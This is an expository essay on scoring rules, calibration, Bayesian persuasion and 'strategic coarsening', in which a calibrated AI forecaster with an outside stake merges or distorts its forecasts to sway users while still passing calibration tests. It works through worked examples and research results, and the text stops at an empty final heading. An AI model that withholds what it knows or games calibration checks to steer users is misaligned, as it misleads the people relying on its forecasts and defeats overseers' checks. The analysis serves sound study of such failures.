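# Whether strictly proper scoring rules make an AI forecaster report everything it knows about an outcome

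## What would it mean for a forecaster to report everything it knows?

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a probability forecast (a 70% chance of rain) and the outcome (it rained) and returns a number that grades the forecast. Meteorologists have graded forecasters this way since the mid-twentieth century, and machine learning engineers now use the same formulas to train models that output probabilities. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting the probabilities it actually believes. To check whether such a rule also makes it report everything it knows, we first need to define "everything it knows". An example with two imaginary weather forecasters will give us most of the definition.

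### Two calibrated forecasters

Take a town where rain falls on half of all days. One forecaster says 50% every morning. The other says 80% on half of the mornings and 20% on the rest. Over 100 days, rain falls on 40 of the 50 days with an 80% forecast and on 10 of the 50 days with a 20% forecast. (The town is fictional, and the arithmetic about it here and below is original working, not a published result.)

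Both forecasters are *calibrated*, meaning that among all the days with forecast p, rain falls on a share p, or P(rain | forecast = p) = p. Calibration is a weak requirement. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that the long-run frequency of rain is always a calibrated forecast. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call a forecaster who repeats that frequency every day "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the frequency.

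The two forecasters do get different scores. The *Brier score* is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 on a rainy day and 0.64 on a dry one, so the 80% days average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and by symmetry so do the 20% days. The 50% forecaster scores 0.25 every time. The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It averages 0.500 for the 80%/20% forecaster and 0.693 for the 50% forecaster. Lower is better for both scores, though much of the literature flips the sign.

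What makes these scores *strictly proper* is easy to see for the Brier score. If the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term vanishes only at q = p. On a day with an 80% chance of rain, the expected score is 0.16 for a report of 80%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.20 for 100%. Many reasonable-looking scores don't favor the honest report. Under the plain distance between q and y, the expected score is 0.32 for the honest 80% and only 0.20 for 100%, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Under a *merely proper* rule, the truth is a best report, but other reports can tie with it. One such rule gives one penalty point whenever the forecast falls on the wrong side of 50%. On the same day, reports of 60%, 80% and 100% all have an expected penalty of 0.2, and a forecaster could give the same forecast on its 60%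 days and its 80% days without worsening its expected score.

The 80/20 forecaster has more *refinement*, the degree to which calibrated forecasts separate cases with different chances. Calibrated forecaster A is more refined than calibrated forecaster B if blurring A's forecasts can produce B's and the two don't make the same forecasts equally often. Blurring can produce B's forecasts exactly when the two sets of forecasts can be paired so that E[a | b] = b, meaning that A's forecasts average b wherever B forecasts b. Here 80% and 20% average 50%. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (Masnadi-Shirazi, 2013) lists sharpness, resolution and sufficiency among the names other fields use for the same idea.

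Suppose the 80/20 forecaster keeps reading the same barometer but starts saying 50% every morning. The merged forecast is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5, so the forecaster is still calibrated. This is *coarsening*, which means giving one forecast to cases the forecaster knows have different probabilities, while staying calibrated. The Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.25, and the difference of 0.09 is the *score loss from coarsening*. Every strictly proper score worsens on average under such a merger.

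A forecaster's *information set* is everything it has available when it makes a forecast. *Maximal refinement* means reporting P(outcome | information set), without merging cases that have different probabilities. A forecaster can do this without being omniscient. DeGroot and Fienberg's most refined forecaster says only 0% or 100% and is always right, but someone with only a mediocre barometer may be unable to go beyond 80% and 20%, and someone with no instruments at all is maximally refined at 50%. So two forecasters can both say 50% every day for a year, with one reporting all it knows and the other withholding what its barometer shows.

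Masnadi-Shirazi rules out the second case by definition. He requires that different evidence always lead to a different forecast, and concludes that refinement depends only on the data and is outside the forecaster's control. That requirement is too strong even for honest forecasters, since two different pressure readings can imply the same chance of rain. It also assumes that the behaviour at issue here never occurs.

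### Blackwell's ordering

Refinement matters to people who use forecasts because of a result by the mathematician David Blackwell. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) compares sources of information about an unknown state of the world. One source is more informative than another if someone who has the first can imitate the second by adding noise to it.

QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online economics lecture, compares a signal that leads to beliefs of 80% or 20% with one that leads to 60% or 40%. A forecaster with the first signal can imitate the second by swapping the high and low forecasts on a random third of days, then relabeling them 60% and 40%. The chance of rain on a "60%" day is then ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.6, which matches the forecast. A forecaster with only the 60/40 signal can't recover the 80/20 forecasts, because adding noise can't supply the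 missing information.

Every rational user who decides alone therefore does at least as well with the more informative source. They can imitate the weaker source and follow the plan they would have used with it, or they may find a better one. Suppose getting soaked counts as a loss of 1 and carrying an umbrella as a loss of 0.3. With the 50% forecaster, the user does best to carry the umbrella every day, for an average loss of 0.30. With the 80/20 forecaster, the user can leave it at home on the 20% days, and the average loss falls to ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.25. A user with a very light umbrella (a loss of 0.1) carries it every day with either forecaster and does equally well with both.

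Conversely, if every user, whatever they stand to gain or lose, does at least as well with one source as with another, then the first source's reports can be used to simulate the second's. Blackwell's 1951 paper proved this for two possible states, such as rain or no rain, and his 1953 paper proved the general case. For calibrated forecasters, DeGroot and Fienberg showed that Blackwell's ordering is the same as refinement.

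The ordering doesn't rank every pair of forecasters, though. A third calibrated forecaster in the town might say 100% on a quarter of the days and 33⅓% on the rest. It cannot imitate the 80/20 forecaster, because it never goes as low as 20%, and the 80/20 forecaster cannot imitate the third, because it never goes above 80%. The umbrella user prefers the 80/20 forecaster, but somebody who acts only when rain is at least 90% likely prefers the third. The Brier and log scores also rank the two differently. The third forecaster's Brier score is ¾ × ⅓ × ⅔ = 0.167, slightly worse than the 80/20 forecaster's 0.16, while its log score is 0.477, better than 0.500. Bröcker thought it plausible that the ranking in such cases would depend on the scoring rule, as it does here. Maximal refinement is still unambiguous, because the probability given the whole information set is at least as refined as any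 other calibrated forecast that the forecaster could compute from that set.

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed his score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) to stop forecasters from "hedging" or "playing the system". His version adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, double the range used here. I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea of propriety back to Good, and they call Leonard Savage's 1971 paper characterising proper scores a landmark. In those decades, scores were mostly a way to reward human experts for stating their opinions as probabilities. DeGroot and Fienberg connected such scores with Blackwell's work in the early 1980s.

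### Three ceilings on refinement

The phrase "what the forecaster knows" is clear enough for a person with a barometer, but it can mean at least three things for a trained neural network. Each meaning sets its own limit on how refined a forecast can be.

The input ceiling is P(rain | input), the best forecast anyone could make, given unlimited skill, from the data the network receives. The network ceiling is P(rain | internal state), the best forecast anyone could make from the internal state the trained network computes from those data. The answer ceiling is P(rain | answer), the best forecast a user could make from the published number alone. Refinement can only stay the same or fall from each ceiling to the next, because processing can lose information about the rain but cannot create any.

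Suppose the network forecasts rain from a satellite image. A perfect reading of the image would support a forecast of 90% on half the days and 10% on the other half. The network misreads one image in eight, mistaking a 90% day for a 10% day or the reverse, so when its internal state indicates rain, the chance of rain is ⅞ × 0.9 + ⅛ × 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose it nevertheless answers 50% every time.

| Ceiling | Best calibrated forecasts | Brier score |
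|---|---|---|
| Input | 90% or 10% | 0.09 |
| Network | 80% or 20% | 0.16 |
| Answer | 50% | 0.25 |

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) has an example with the same input and output: a classifier that always outputs ½ although its input supports 0.9 or 0.1. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.16 worse than its input allows. The paper also points out that recalibrating the outputs afterwards cannot recover any of this loss, because the output no longer distinguishes the cases. Its analysis of classifiers does not include an internal state between input and output. Adding one is an extension, but it only requires applying the paper's theorem on nested levels of information twice. This splits the 0.16 into 0.07 for misreading images and 0.09 for answering vaguely.

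The 0.07 loss is a lack of skill, which more candid reporting would not remove. The 0.09 loss is information that the network has but the user does not get. The score reflects only the total, so a poor score does not show which loss is responsible. A model that falls short of the input ceiling may be reporting everything it has worked out. Even a model that beats every human forecaster may be giving the same forecast for cases it can tell apart.

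### A probability is not the evidence behind it

Even a maximally refined forecast gives the user only a probability. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, gives an example with two calibrated experts who each say either ¼ or ¾. Both say ¼ with probability 1/16, both say ¾ with probability 9/16, and they disagree the rest of the time. The event happens exactly when they agree, so a user who would be quite uncertain after hearing one expert can tell from both forecasts whether it will happen.

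In DeGroot's example the forecasts pass the evidence on, because a user can tell from each expert's number which signal that expert received. Forecasts don't always do this. Suppose that rain falls exactly when two instruments show the same colour, and that each instrument shows red or blue with equal chance, independently of the other. The forecaster reads one instrument and the user reads the other. The chance of rain is 50% whichever colour the forecaster sees, so it says 50% every day. This forecast is maximally refined, since the forecaster never merges cases with different probabilities. But if the forecaster reported the colour it saw, the user would know for certain whether it was going to rain. For a user with no information of their own, the probability is all that matters about this one event. When a user does have other information, the forecaster can get the best expected score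 its evidence allows and still leave out the most useful thing it could have told them.

### The question for systems that only answer questions

"Everything it knows about an outcome" therefore has to mean only the probability of that outcome given all the forecaster's information. Even this narrow sense matters a good deal for an AI system whose only job is to answer questions. The system takes no actions of its own, so it has influence only through the forecasts people use to make decisions, and that influence depends on which cases the forecasts distinguish. If it says 50% where it could have said 80% or 20%, its answers still pass a calibration check, but its users make worse decisions.

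DeGroot remarked in 1987 that a human expert can clearly report something other than the probability they hold, while a computer program may be unable to. That was a fair guess about the expert systems of the time, but a trained network has an internal state and an output, and only training determines how the output relates to the internal state.

The question is whether training on a strictly proper score brings a forecaster to maximal refinement and keeps it there. The worrying failure is *strategic coarsening*, which is coarsening chosen for its effect on the people who use the forecast. A forecaster has a motive to do this only if it has an *outside stake*, meaning something it gains from a forecast apart from its score. DeGroot and Fienberg saw little reason to believe that human forecasters care only about their scores. Let λ be the *weight on the score*, meaning how much one unit of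 Brier score counts against one unit of the outside stake. A forecaster that blurs 80% and 20% into 50% then loses 0.09λ per forecast on average, so it benefits from blurring whenever the outside stake is worth more than that. Refinement can also fail without an outside stake if the forecast changes the outcome, the model lacks the capacity or training to use its input, conditions shift, or nobody scores the forecasts after release.

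## How can a calibrated forecaster gain by being vague, and who loses?

Suppose the 80/20 forecaster in the rainy town also rents umbrellas to the umbrella user from before. If it switches to saying 50% every morning, the user rents an umbrella every day instead of on half the days. The forecaster stays calibrated and rents out twice as many umbrellas, while the user's average loss rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

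This works because people change what they do only when a probability crosses a threshold. The customer rents an umbrella at 50% as well as at 80%, so an honest 80% is higher than the forecaster needs. By giving the wetter and drier days the same averaged forecast, it can rent out umbrellas on the drier days too.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists study such gains under the name *Bayesian persuasion*, in which one party chooses what another will learn and the other responds rationally. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) explains the idea with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can't lie, because the law makes him report the full result of his investigation, but he can choose which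 tests to run and which witnesses to question.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones. It flags 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of all defendants, and exactly half of those are guilty. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

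The only limit on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs must average out to the 30% she started with, as they do here (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%). Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any set of beliefs with the right average, some investigation produces it, so the prosecutor can use a graph to find the best one. The graph plots the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief in guilt. The payoff is 0 below 50% and 1 from there up. A string stretched over the top of the plot rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between 0% and 50%, so its height at 30% is 0.6. That height is the *persuasion value*, the most the prosecutor can get.

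A calibrated forecaster does best by revealing nothing if its payoff curve is concave (bulges upward) everywhere, and by revealing everything if the curve is convex (sags) everywhere. If the curve is a straight line, the choice makes no difference. For example, a forecaster whose payoff rises in proportion to its stated chance of rain gains nothing by being vague, because calibrated forecasts always average to the base rate.

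All of this requires committing to a reporting plan before seeing the evidence. If the prosecutor could decide what to report afterward, he would flag everyone, the flag would be uninformative, and the judge would go back to acquitting everyone. The law prevents this in the courtroom, but it is less obvious what would hold a forecaster to its plan when users can't see how it computes its forecasts.

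### A user who checks only calibration

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) models a user who knows nothing about the weather or the forecaster's method and relies on a calibration test alone to decide whether to trust a forecast. Each day the user compares every forecast used so far with how often the event happened on the days it was issued, with more weight on forecasts used more often. If the average gap is within a tolerance, which shrinks toward zero as the record grows, the user takes today's forecast at face value and acts on it. Otherwise the user ignores the forecast that day, and the forecaster incurs a penalty.

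The paper's rain example happens to use the same odds as the town example. Over ten days, a forecaster that honestly says 80% or 20% passes the test, as does one that blurs these forecasts into 60% and 40%. A forecaster that says 100% or 0% fails, because it rains on only four of its five "100%" days.

Jain and Perchet's Lemma 1 describes all the forecasts that can pass a calibration test in the long run. It assumes that the forecaster knows the true chances and that the process is stationary and ergodic, meaning that its statistical pattern stays the same over time and long-run averages are the same in every run. Under those conditions, a calibrated forecaster's forecasts are always a *mean-preserving contraction* of the truthful ones. This is the blurring used earlier to define refinement, in which the forecaster pools some fraction of the days with each true chance and announces the average.

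By the law of large numbers, the share of rainy days among those when the forecaster says 60% approaches the average true chance of rain on those days. Calibration requires that share to approach 60%, so the true chances must average 60%. Conversely, a forecaster can produce any contraction that uses finitely many forecast values by drawing each day's forecast at random, with fixed probabilities that depend on that day's true chance. The law of large numbers then keeps the forecaster calibrated.

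By Theorem 1, the forecaster's highest possible long-run average payoff is the full persuasion value, with the distribution of true chances taking the place of the judge's initial belief. As long as the forecaster passes the test, the user acts on every forecast, so the forecaster's average payoff depends only on how often it makes each one. Lemma 1 gives the possible frequencies, and the persuasion value is by definition the highest payoff they allow. The umbrella renter reaches it by forecasting 50% every day.

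The forecaster could try to do even better by occasionally failing the test on purpose. Forecasts from failed days still enter the record, so it could use those days to offset exaggerations on days when the user is listening. Jain and Perchet show that the gain from this is at most proportional to the share of failed days. They then assume a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain, about 2.4 times a bound on the forecaster's payoffs. With a milder penalty, the forecaster might prefer to be miscalibrated.

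So the test plays the same role as the law in the courtroom. A forecaster that overuses its most profitable forecast becomes miscalibrated, but the test doesn't reward it for separating cases that it could merge. Passing doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything, since Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that one with no knowledge of the process can stay calibrated. In Jain and Perchet's model, knowledge lets the forecaster profit more from choosing which cases to merge.

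### A platform that profits from uncertainty

Jain and Perchet apply their result to a financial platform that announces a daily probability that the market will be in its high state. The market has a 95% chance of staying in the same state each day, so the true chance of a high day is 95% after a high day and 5% after a low one. High and low days are equally common. Users want to invest only on high days.

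The platform benefits when users spend more time on it, and vague forecasts keep them there longer because they research until they are 95% confident. It also benefits from a reputation for precision, which grows with the squared distance of the forecast from 50%. For suitable weights on these two benefits, the platform does best by announcing forecasts of 15% and 85%.

When the true chance is 5%, it announces 15% with probability 8/9 and 85% with probability 1/9. When the true chance is 95%, it announces 85% with probability 8/9 and 15% with probability 1/9. Over 1,800 typical days, this works out as follows (original working):

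| True chance | Days | Days announced as 15% | Days announced as 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 800, of which 40 high | 100, of which 5 high |
| 95% | 900 | 100, of which 95 high | 800, of which 760 high |
| Total | 1,800 | 900, of which 135 high | 900, of which 765 high |

Since 135/900 = 15% and 765/900 = 85%, both announcements are calibrated.

This version of coarsening distorts the forecast more than rounding would. On one day in nine, the platform announces close to the opposite of what it knows, such as 85% when the true chance is 5%. A user who follows the forecast makes the right call 85% of the time instead of 95% (original working). A user who does the extra research still reaches 95% confidence but spends time on it, and the platform profits from that time.

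The platform would like to announce 0% and 100% for its reputation, but calibrated announcements must be averages of the true 5% and 95%, so they can't fall outside that range. The more weight the platform puts on reputation, the closer its announcements move to 5% and 95%. Announcements of 15% and 85% pass the calibration test, but they worsen the Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.1275.

### Penalties and tolerances for miscalibration

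In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) reach a related result with a customer who reasons about the platform's motives instead of counting outcomes. The platform promotes products by stating the probability that each one is good. The customer can't see the platform's algorithm, but the platform incurs a penalty, representing damage to its reputation, in proportion to the average gap between the stated probabilities and the true ones.

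In one of their examples, a quarter of the products are good, and the customer is willing to buy a product if its chance of being good is at least 50%. The platform would like to forecast 50% for all the good products and a third of the bad ones, and 0% for the rest. Half of all products would then have an accurate 50% forecast, and the customer would buy them. But the platform is tempted to give more bad products a 50% forecast. Each additional 1% of products raises sales by at most 1% of all products, and raises average miscalibration by half a percentage point. The temptation therefore disappears if the penalty per unit of miscalibration is at least twice the value of a sale (original working from their set-up). At half that penalty, the customer buys only half of the products with a 50% forecast, which keeps the platform honest but halves its sales. With no penalty, the customer buys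 nothing, because the platform would give every product whichever forecast sells best.

A heavier penalty for miscalibration therefore helps the platform, because it makes vague forecasts credible. Guo and Shmaya contrast this with older models with a penalty for lying, in which the speaker has to name a state of the world ("this product is good") and a high enough penalty leads to full disclosure. A speaker who may state probabilities can avoid the penalty by being accurate and vague. Guo and Shmaya add that their results also hold for a platform with only partial information about its products, which is the usual position of a forecaster.

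How the penalty grows also matters. Guo and Shmaya consider a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount that miscalibration adds to the expected log score. Slight exaggeration then incurs almost no penalty, so an honest 50% is too easy to fake, and the platform has to exaggerate to be credible. If one unit of this divergence cancels the gain from one sale, the platform announces about 82% for products with a 50% chance of being good.

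Guo and Shmaya also found what looks like exaggeration on a real platform. The property site Redfin defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 hot homes they tracked in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018, 53.1% had an offer accepted in that time. This fits the model, but a merely inaccurate algorithm could produce the same figure.

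Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, study a forecaster that is allowed a limited amount of calibration error. They treat it as starting from perfectly calibrated forecasts, which may already be coarse, and then distorting them. If its payoff depends only on the forecast, and the limit applies to the average absolute error, it does best to make high forecasts too high and low forecasts too low, and to leave the middle calibrated. A forecaster that is allowed some error can therefore exaggerate as well as be vague.

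*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) weakens the test in a different way. Under *decision calibration*, forecasts only have to be right on average across all the cases that lead a user to the same action. The umbrella user carries an umbrella at both 60% and 100%. If the chance of rain is 80% on every umbrella day, a forecaster could say 60% on half of those days and 100% on the other half and still be decision-calibrated. Users who act on such forecasts still can't do better by consistently swapping one action for another.

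Tang and colleagues also drop the assumption that the forecaster knows the true probabilities. Their algorithm learns a persuasive forecaster from past data, and the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on how many inputs are possible. With a single user, it does about as well as a sender who knows the full distribution and chooses from the same class of forecasters. A system can therefore learn strategic coarsening from ordinary training data if its objective rewards the effect on users.

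### What rational users lose

By Blackwell's theorem, a rational user who decides alone can't gain from coarsening. How much they lose depends on the decision. In the courtroom example, a judge with no evidence acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With the prosecutor's investigation, she acquits 40% of defendants, all innocent, and convicts 60%, half of them guilty. She is still right 70% of the time (40% + 30%, original working), so the investigation doesn't help her, although a full one would make her right every time.

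Users may never notice such a loss. Jain and Perchet prove that someone who takes calibrated forecasts at face value has no *regret*, meaning that over all the days with a given forecast, no single action would have served them better in the long run than the one they took. The umbrella customer who hears 50% every day has no regret either, because carrying the umbrella every day is the best response to that forecast. The missing 0.05 would have come from forecasts the customer never heard.

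Users can't reliably protect themselves by learning from experience. Suppose a user ignores the stated numbers and responds to each forecast with the action that has worked best after that forecast so far, as many standard learning algorithms do. Jain and Perchet show that the forecaster can do at least as well against this user as under the calibration test, and sometimes better. In their example, the forecaster uses one label for 20% days and another for 80% days, then swaps the labels halfway through the game. The user's running totals adjust to the swap so slowly that the forecaster averages about 2.5 per period, compared with 2 under the test.

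### When a vaguer signal helps

A less detailed forecast can help people who don't combine evidence correctly. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) consider an AI designer who wants the user to make good decisions. The designer should reveal the full forecast if the user combines it correctly with their own judgment. If the user doesn't, and the designer knows what the user's own evidence indicates, a yes/no message with a well-chosen threshold leads to better decisions than the full forecast.

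For example, a loan officer who distrusts the AI might reject an applicant whose forecast chance of repayment is 60%, even though the evidence as a whole favors approval. If the AI instead reports only "above 50%" for both this applicant and others at 90%, the officer may find that encouraging enough to approve them all.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this in late 2024 with 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. After a practice round, each specialist judged 50 real loan applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned ten cents per correct decision. The AI model was trained on data from 300,000 applicants and received all the information the specialists saw.

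| AI information shown with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
| Full probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 70% | 66.6% |

With the 50% threshold, the specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate than with the full probability and 6 points more accurate than without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than with the full probability. The 4-point gain shrinks to about 3 points after adjusting for differences between the applications, but remains statistically significant. With the other two thresholds, the specialists did no better than without AI. Approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time and following the AI 82% of the time, so even in the best condition the specialists achieved only about half of the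 AI's 16-point advantage over approving everyone.

The task suited a 50% threshold unusually well. The specialists had no information that the AI lacked, and a wrong approval was as bad for them as a wrong rejection. A rational specialist would therefore have needed to know only which side of 50% the forecast was on, and the message was enough for that. But a lender who approves loans only when the forecast is above 80% could not decide knowing only that it was above 50%.

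By contrast, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy for AI-assisted fact-checking was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and show people its full prediction on the rest. This held even though people also gave the AI too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgment. Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, gives a theoretical reason to be cautious about redesigning information to correct biased reasoning, because this is hardest in the decisions where information is most valuable. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, have registered a follow-up experiment that adapts the signal to each underwriter's past decisions. Their model predicts a further gain of 2.5 points.

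### Who chooses what to merge

The designer in the loan study announces the threshold in advance and wants what the user wants. The AI still computes the full probability, so the designer can move or remove the threshold if it does harm. In strategic coarsening, the forecaster decides what to merge for its own benefit and shows users only the result.

Openness alone doesn't protect users. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but that knowledge doesn't help her. The loan specialists benefited because the designer shared their goal.

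*Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a provider of commercial advice that has a calibrated internal score and shares the losses from errors with a human decision-maker. The human can pay for a closer review. The provider does best by giving the same report for different scores to influence when the human opens a review. It may even give the same report for cases that call for opposite decisions, so a shared interest in avoiding errors doesn't guarantee detailed advice.

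A designer who wants to show users a yes/no signal can have the forecaster report its full probability and then openly apply a threshold, so the forecaster doesn't need to be vague. But a calibration test can't ensure that the forecaster reports its full probability. Jain and Perchet leave open which tests would make truthful forecasting the forecaster's best strategy.

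## Why does a strictly proper score punish coarse forecasts?

Jain and Perchet's forecaster could merge cases without penalty because the user checked only calibration. Under a strictly proper rule, every such merger makes the forecaster's expected score worse. To calculate exactly how much worse, we first split the expected score into three parts.

### Uncertainty, resolution and reliability

Let s(f, c) be the expected score of a forecast f on days when the chance of rain is c. An honest forecaster reports c and gets s(c, c). Statisticians call this expected score the *entropy*, e(c), because it measures how uncertain the outcome is. Any other forecast has a worse expected score, and the gap d(f, c) = s(f, c) − e(c) is the *divergence*.

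| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy e(c) | c(1 − c) | −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c) |
| Divergence d(f, c) | (f − c)² | c ln(c/f) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − f)) |

Bröcker first sorts the days by forecast. Among the days with forecast f, rain falls on some share c, which differs from f if the forecaster is miscalibrated. The average score on those days is e(c) + d(f, c), so over all days

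expected score = E[e(c)] + E[d(f, c)]

He then brings in someone who announces the base rate r every day. Their expected score s(r, c) is the score for rain weighted by c plus the score for no rain weighted by 1 − c, which is a straight-line function of c. Since the shares c average to r, s(r, c) must average to s(r, r) = e(r). But s(r, c) also equals e(c) + d(r, c), so E[e(c)] = e(r) − E[d(r, c)]. Substituting this into the first equation gives Bröcker's equation 13:

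expected score = e(r) − E[d(r, c)] + E[d(f, c)]

The first term is *uncertainty*, which the forecaster can't affect. The second is *resolution*, which measures how far the groups of days differ from the base rate. Higher resolution improves the score. The third is *reliability*, which, despite its name, is a penalty for miscalibration. Here are the Brier scores of four forecasters in the rainy town. The last three sort the days correctly into wetter and drier ones but assign them different probabilities.

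| Forecasts on wetter/drier days | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%/50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80%/20% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 90%/10% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 20%/80% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

The forecaster in the last row has its numbers backwards, but a user who noticed could swap them and recover the 80/20 forecasts. The swap doesn't change resolution, which depends only on which days get the same forecast. Yet the backwards forecaster scores worse than the one who knows nothing. Bröcker warns that when forecasters are miscalibrated, a score may not rank the better informed one first.

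Meteorologists already knew this decomposition for the Brier score. DeGroot and Fienberg had derived a two-part version, calibration plus refinement, for every strictly proper score of a yes/no event. Bröcker extended the decomposition to any finite number of outcomes, such as rain, hail, snow and sunshine.

### The exact loss from merging

Now suppose a forecaster knows that the chance of rain is a but announces b, and stays calibrated because a averages b on the days when it announces b. On each day, announcing b instead of a worsens the expected score by d(b, a). The score loss from coarsening is therefore

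E[d(b, a)]

Both sets of forecasts are calibrated and face the same uncertainty, so this loss must be a loss of resolution. Bröcker's equation 15 confirms this, since it sets the resolution of the coarse forecasts equal to that of the fine ones minus E[d(b, a)]. Under a strictly proper score, d(b, a) is positive whenever b differs from a, so a forecaster who merges cases with different probabilities gets a worse expected score.

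On a graph, the Brier score's entropy e(c) is an arch with a height of 0.16 at 20% and 80%, and 0.25 at 50%. A forecaster who separates the 20% days from the 80% days has an average penalty of 0.16, the height of the straight line between those two points. One who merges them has a higher average penalty, equal to the arch's height at the merged forecast, which is 0.25 if the two kinds of day are equally common. Gneiting and Raftery show that a proper score is strictly proper exactly when the arch has no straight stretches, so a line between any two points on the arch runs below it. In the terms of Bayesian persuasion, a forecaster rewarded only for its score has this arch, turned upside down, as its payoff curve. That curve is strictly convex, so revealing everything is best.

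For the Brier score, the loss is the average squared gap between the probability the forecaster's knowledge supports and the probability it announces. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also write it as the variance of the true chances among cases with the same announced forecast, averaged over the forecasts. Tasche (2021) calls it "grouping loss" in *Calibrating sufficiently* and warns that people who calibrate classifiers easily overlook it.

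For the log score, the loss is a *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much someone who has heard the forecast could still learn about the outcome from the forecaster's information. Merging 80% and 20% into 50% leaves 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats of this information unreported.

The financial platform that announces 15% or 85% when the true chance is 5% or 95% loses much more than someone who rounds a little. The table covers the days when it announces 15% (original working):

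| | True chance 5% (8 in 9 days) | True chance 95% (1 in 9 days) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (0.15 − 0.05)² = 0.01 | (0.15 − 0.95)² = 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Log score | 0.051 | 1.612 | 0.224 |

The log entries are the divergences 0.05 ln(0.05/0.15) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.85) and 0.95 ln(0.95/0.15) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.85). By symmetry, the days with an 85% announcement give the same averages. The platform's Brier score therefore rises from 0.0475 to 0.1275 and its log score from about 0.199 to 0.423. Nearly nine tenths of the increase in the Brier score comes from the one day in nine when the platform announces 15% although its information supports 95%, or 85% although its information supports 5%.

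### When extra information leaves the score unchanged

The same argument applies to a forecaster that ignores part of its evidence, not just to one that knows the true chances and reports them coarsely. Suppose a barometer alone supports a forecast of f, while the barometer and a satellite image together support g. Given both, the chance of rain is g, so announcing f has an expected score of s(f, g), which is worse than e(g) unless f = g.

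Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, prove this for any outcome that is a real number, such as tomorrow's temperature or a stock return. Their Corollary 4 compares two ideal forecasters, each reporting the correct probabilities given its information set, where one set contains everything in the other and possibly more. Under a strictly proper score, the forecaster with more information has an expected score at least as good. The two tie only if the extra information is *conditionally independent* of the outcome, meaning that once the forecaster has the smaller set, the extra information never changes the probabilities. The result also holds occasion by occasion, if the expected score is calculated from the larger set. (The vague forecaster can still get lucky. If an 80% day turns out dry, a forecast of 50% scores better.)

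Holzmann and Eulert's Theorem 3 adds that, of all the forecasts someone could compute from an information set, the probability given the whole set has the best expected score, and any forecast that differs from it with positive probability does worse. Training on a strictly proper score relies on this uniqueness for a single target. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) compares forecasts made with and without an extra signal when there are finitely many signals. Using the extra signal improves the expected score if it changes the probabilities for even one combination of signals that can occur.

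How much a piece of information improves a forecaster's score depends on what else the forecaster knows, so the tie condition can hold for information that would be very useful to another forecaster. In the earlier example with two coloured instruments, where it rains exactly when the colours match, reading one instrument leaves the chance of rain at 50%. A forecaster with only one instrument therefore scores 0.25 under the Brier rule whether or not it reads the instrument. But a forecaster who has already read one instrument improves its score from 0.25 to 0 by reading the other.

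How much a forecaster loses by ignoring information also depends on the question. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) models a monthly series with a yearly cycle. Someone who knows only the current value can improve their expected log score by 0.14 when forecasting one month ahead, by only 0.0004 at about six months, and by 0.49 at twelve months. A forecaster who ignored the current value would therefore lose almost nothing on six-month questions and a great deal on twelve-month ones.

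### A user at every threshold

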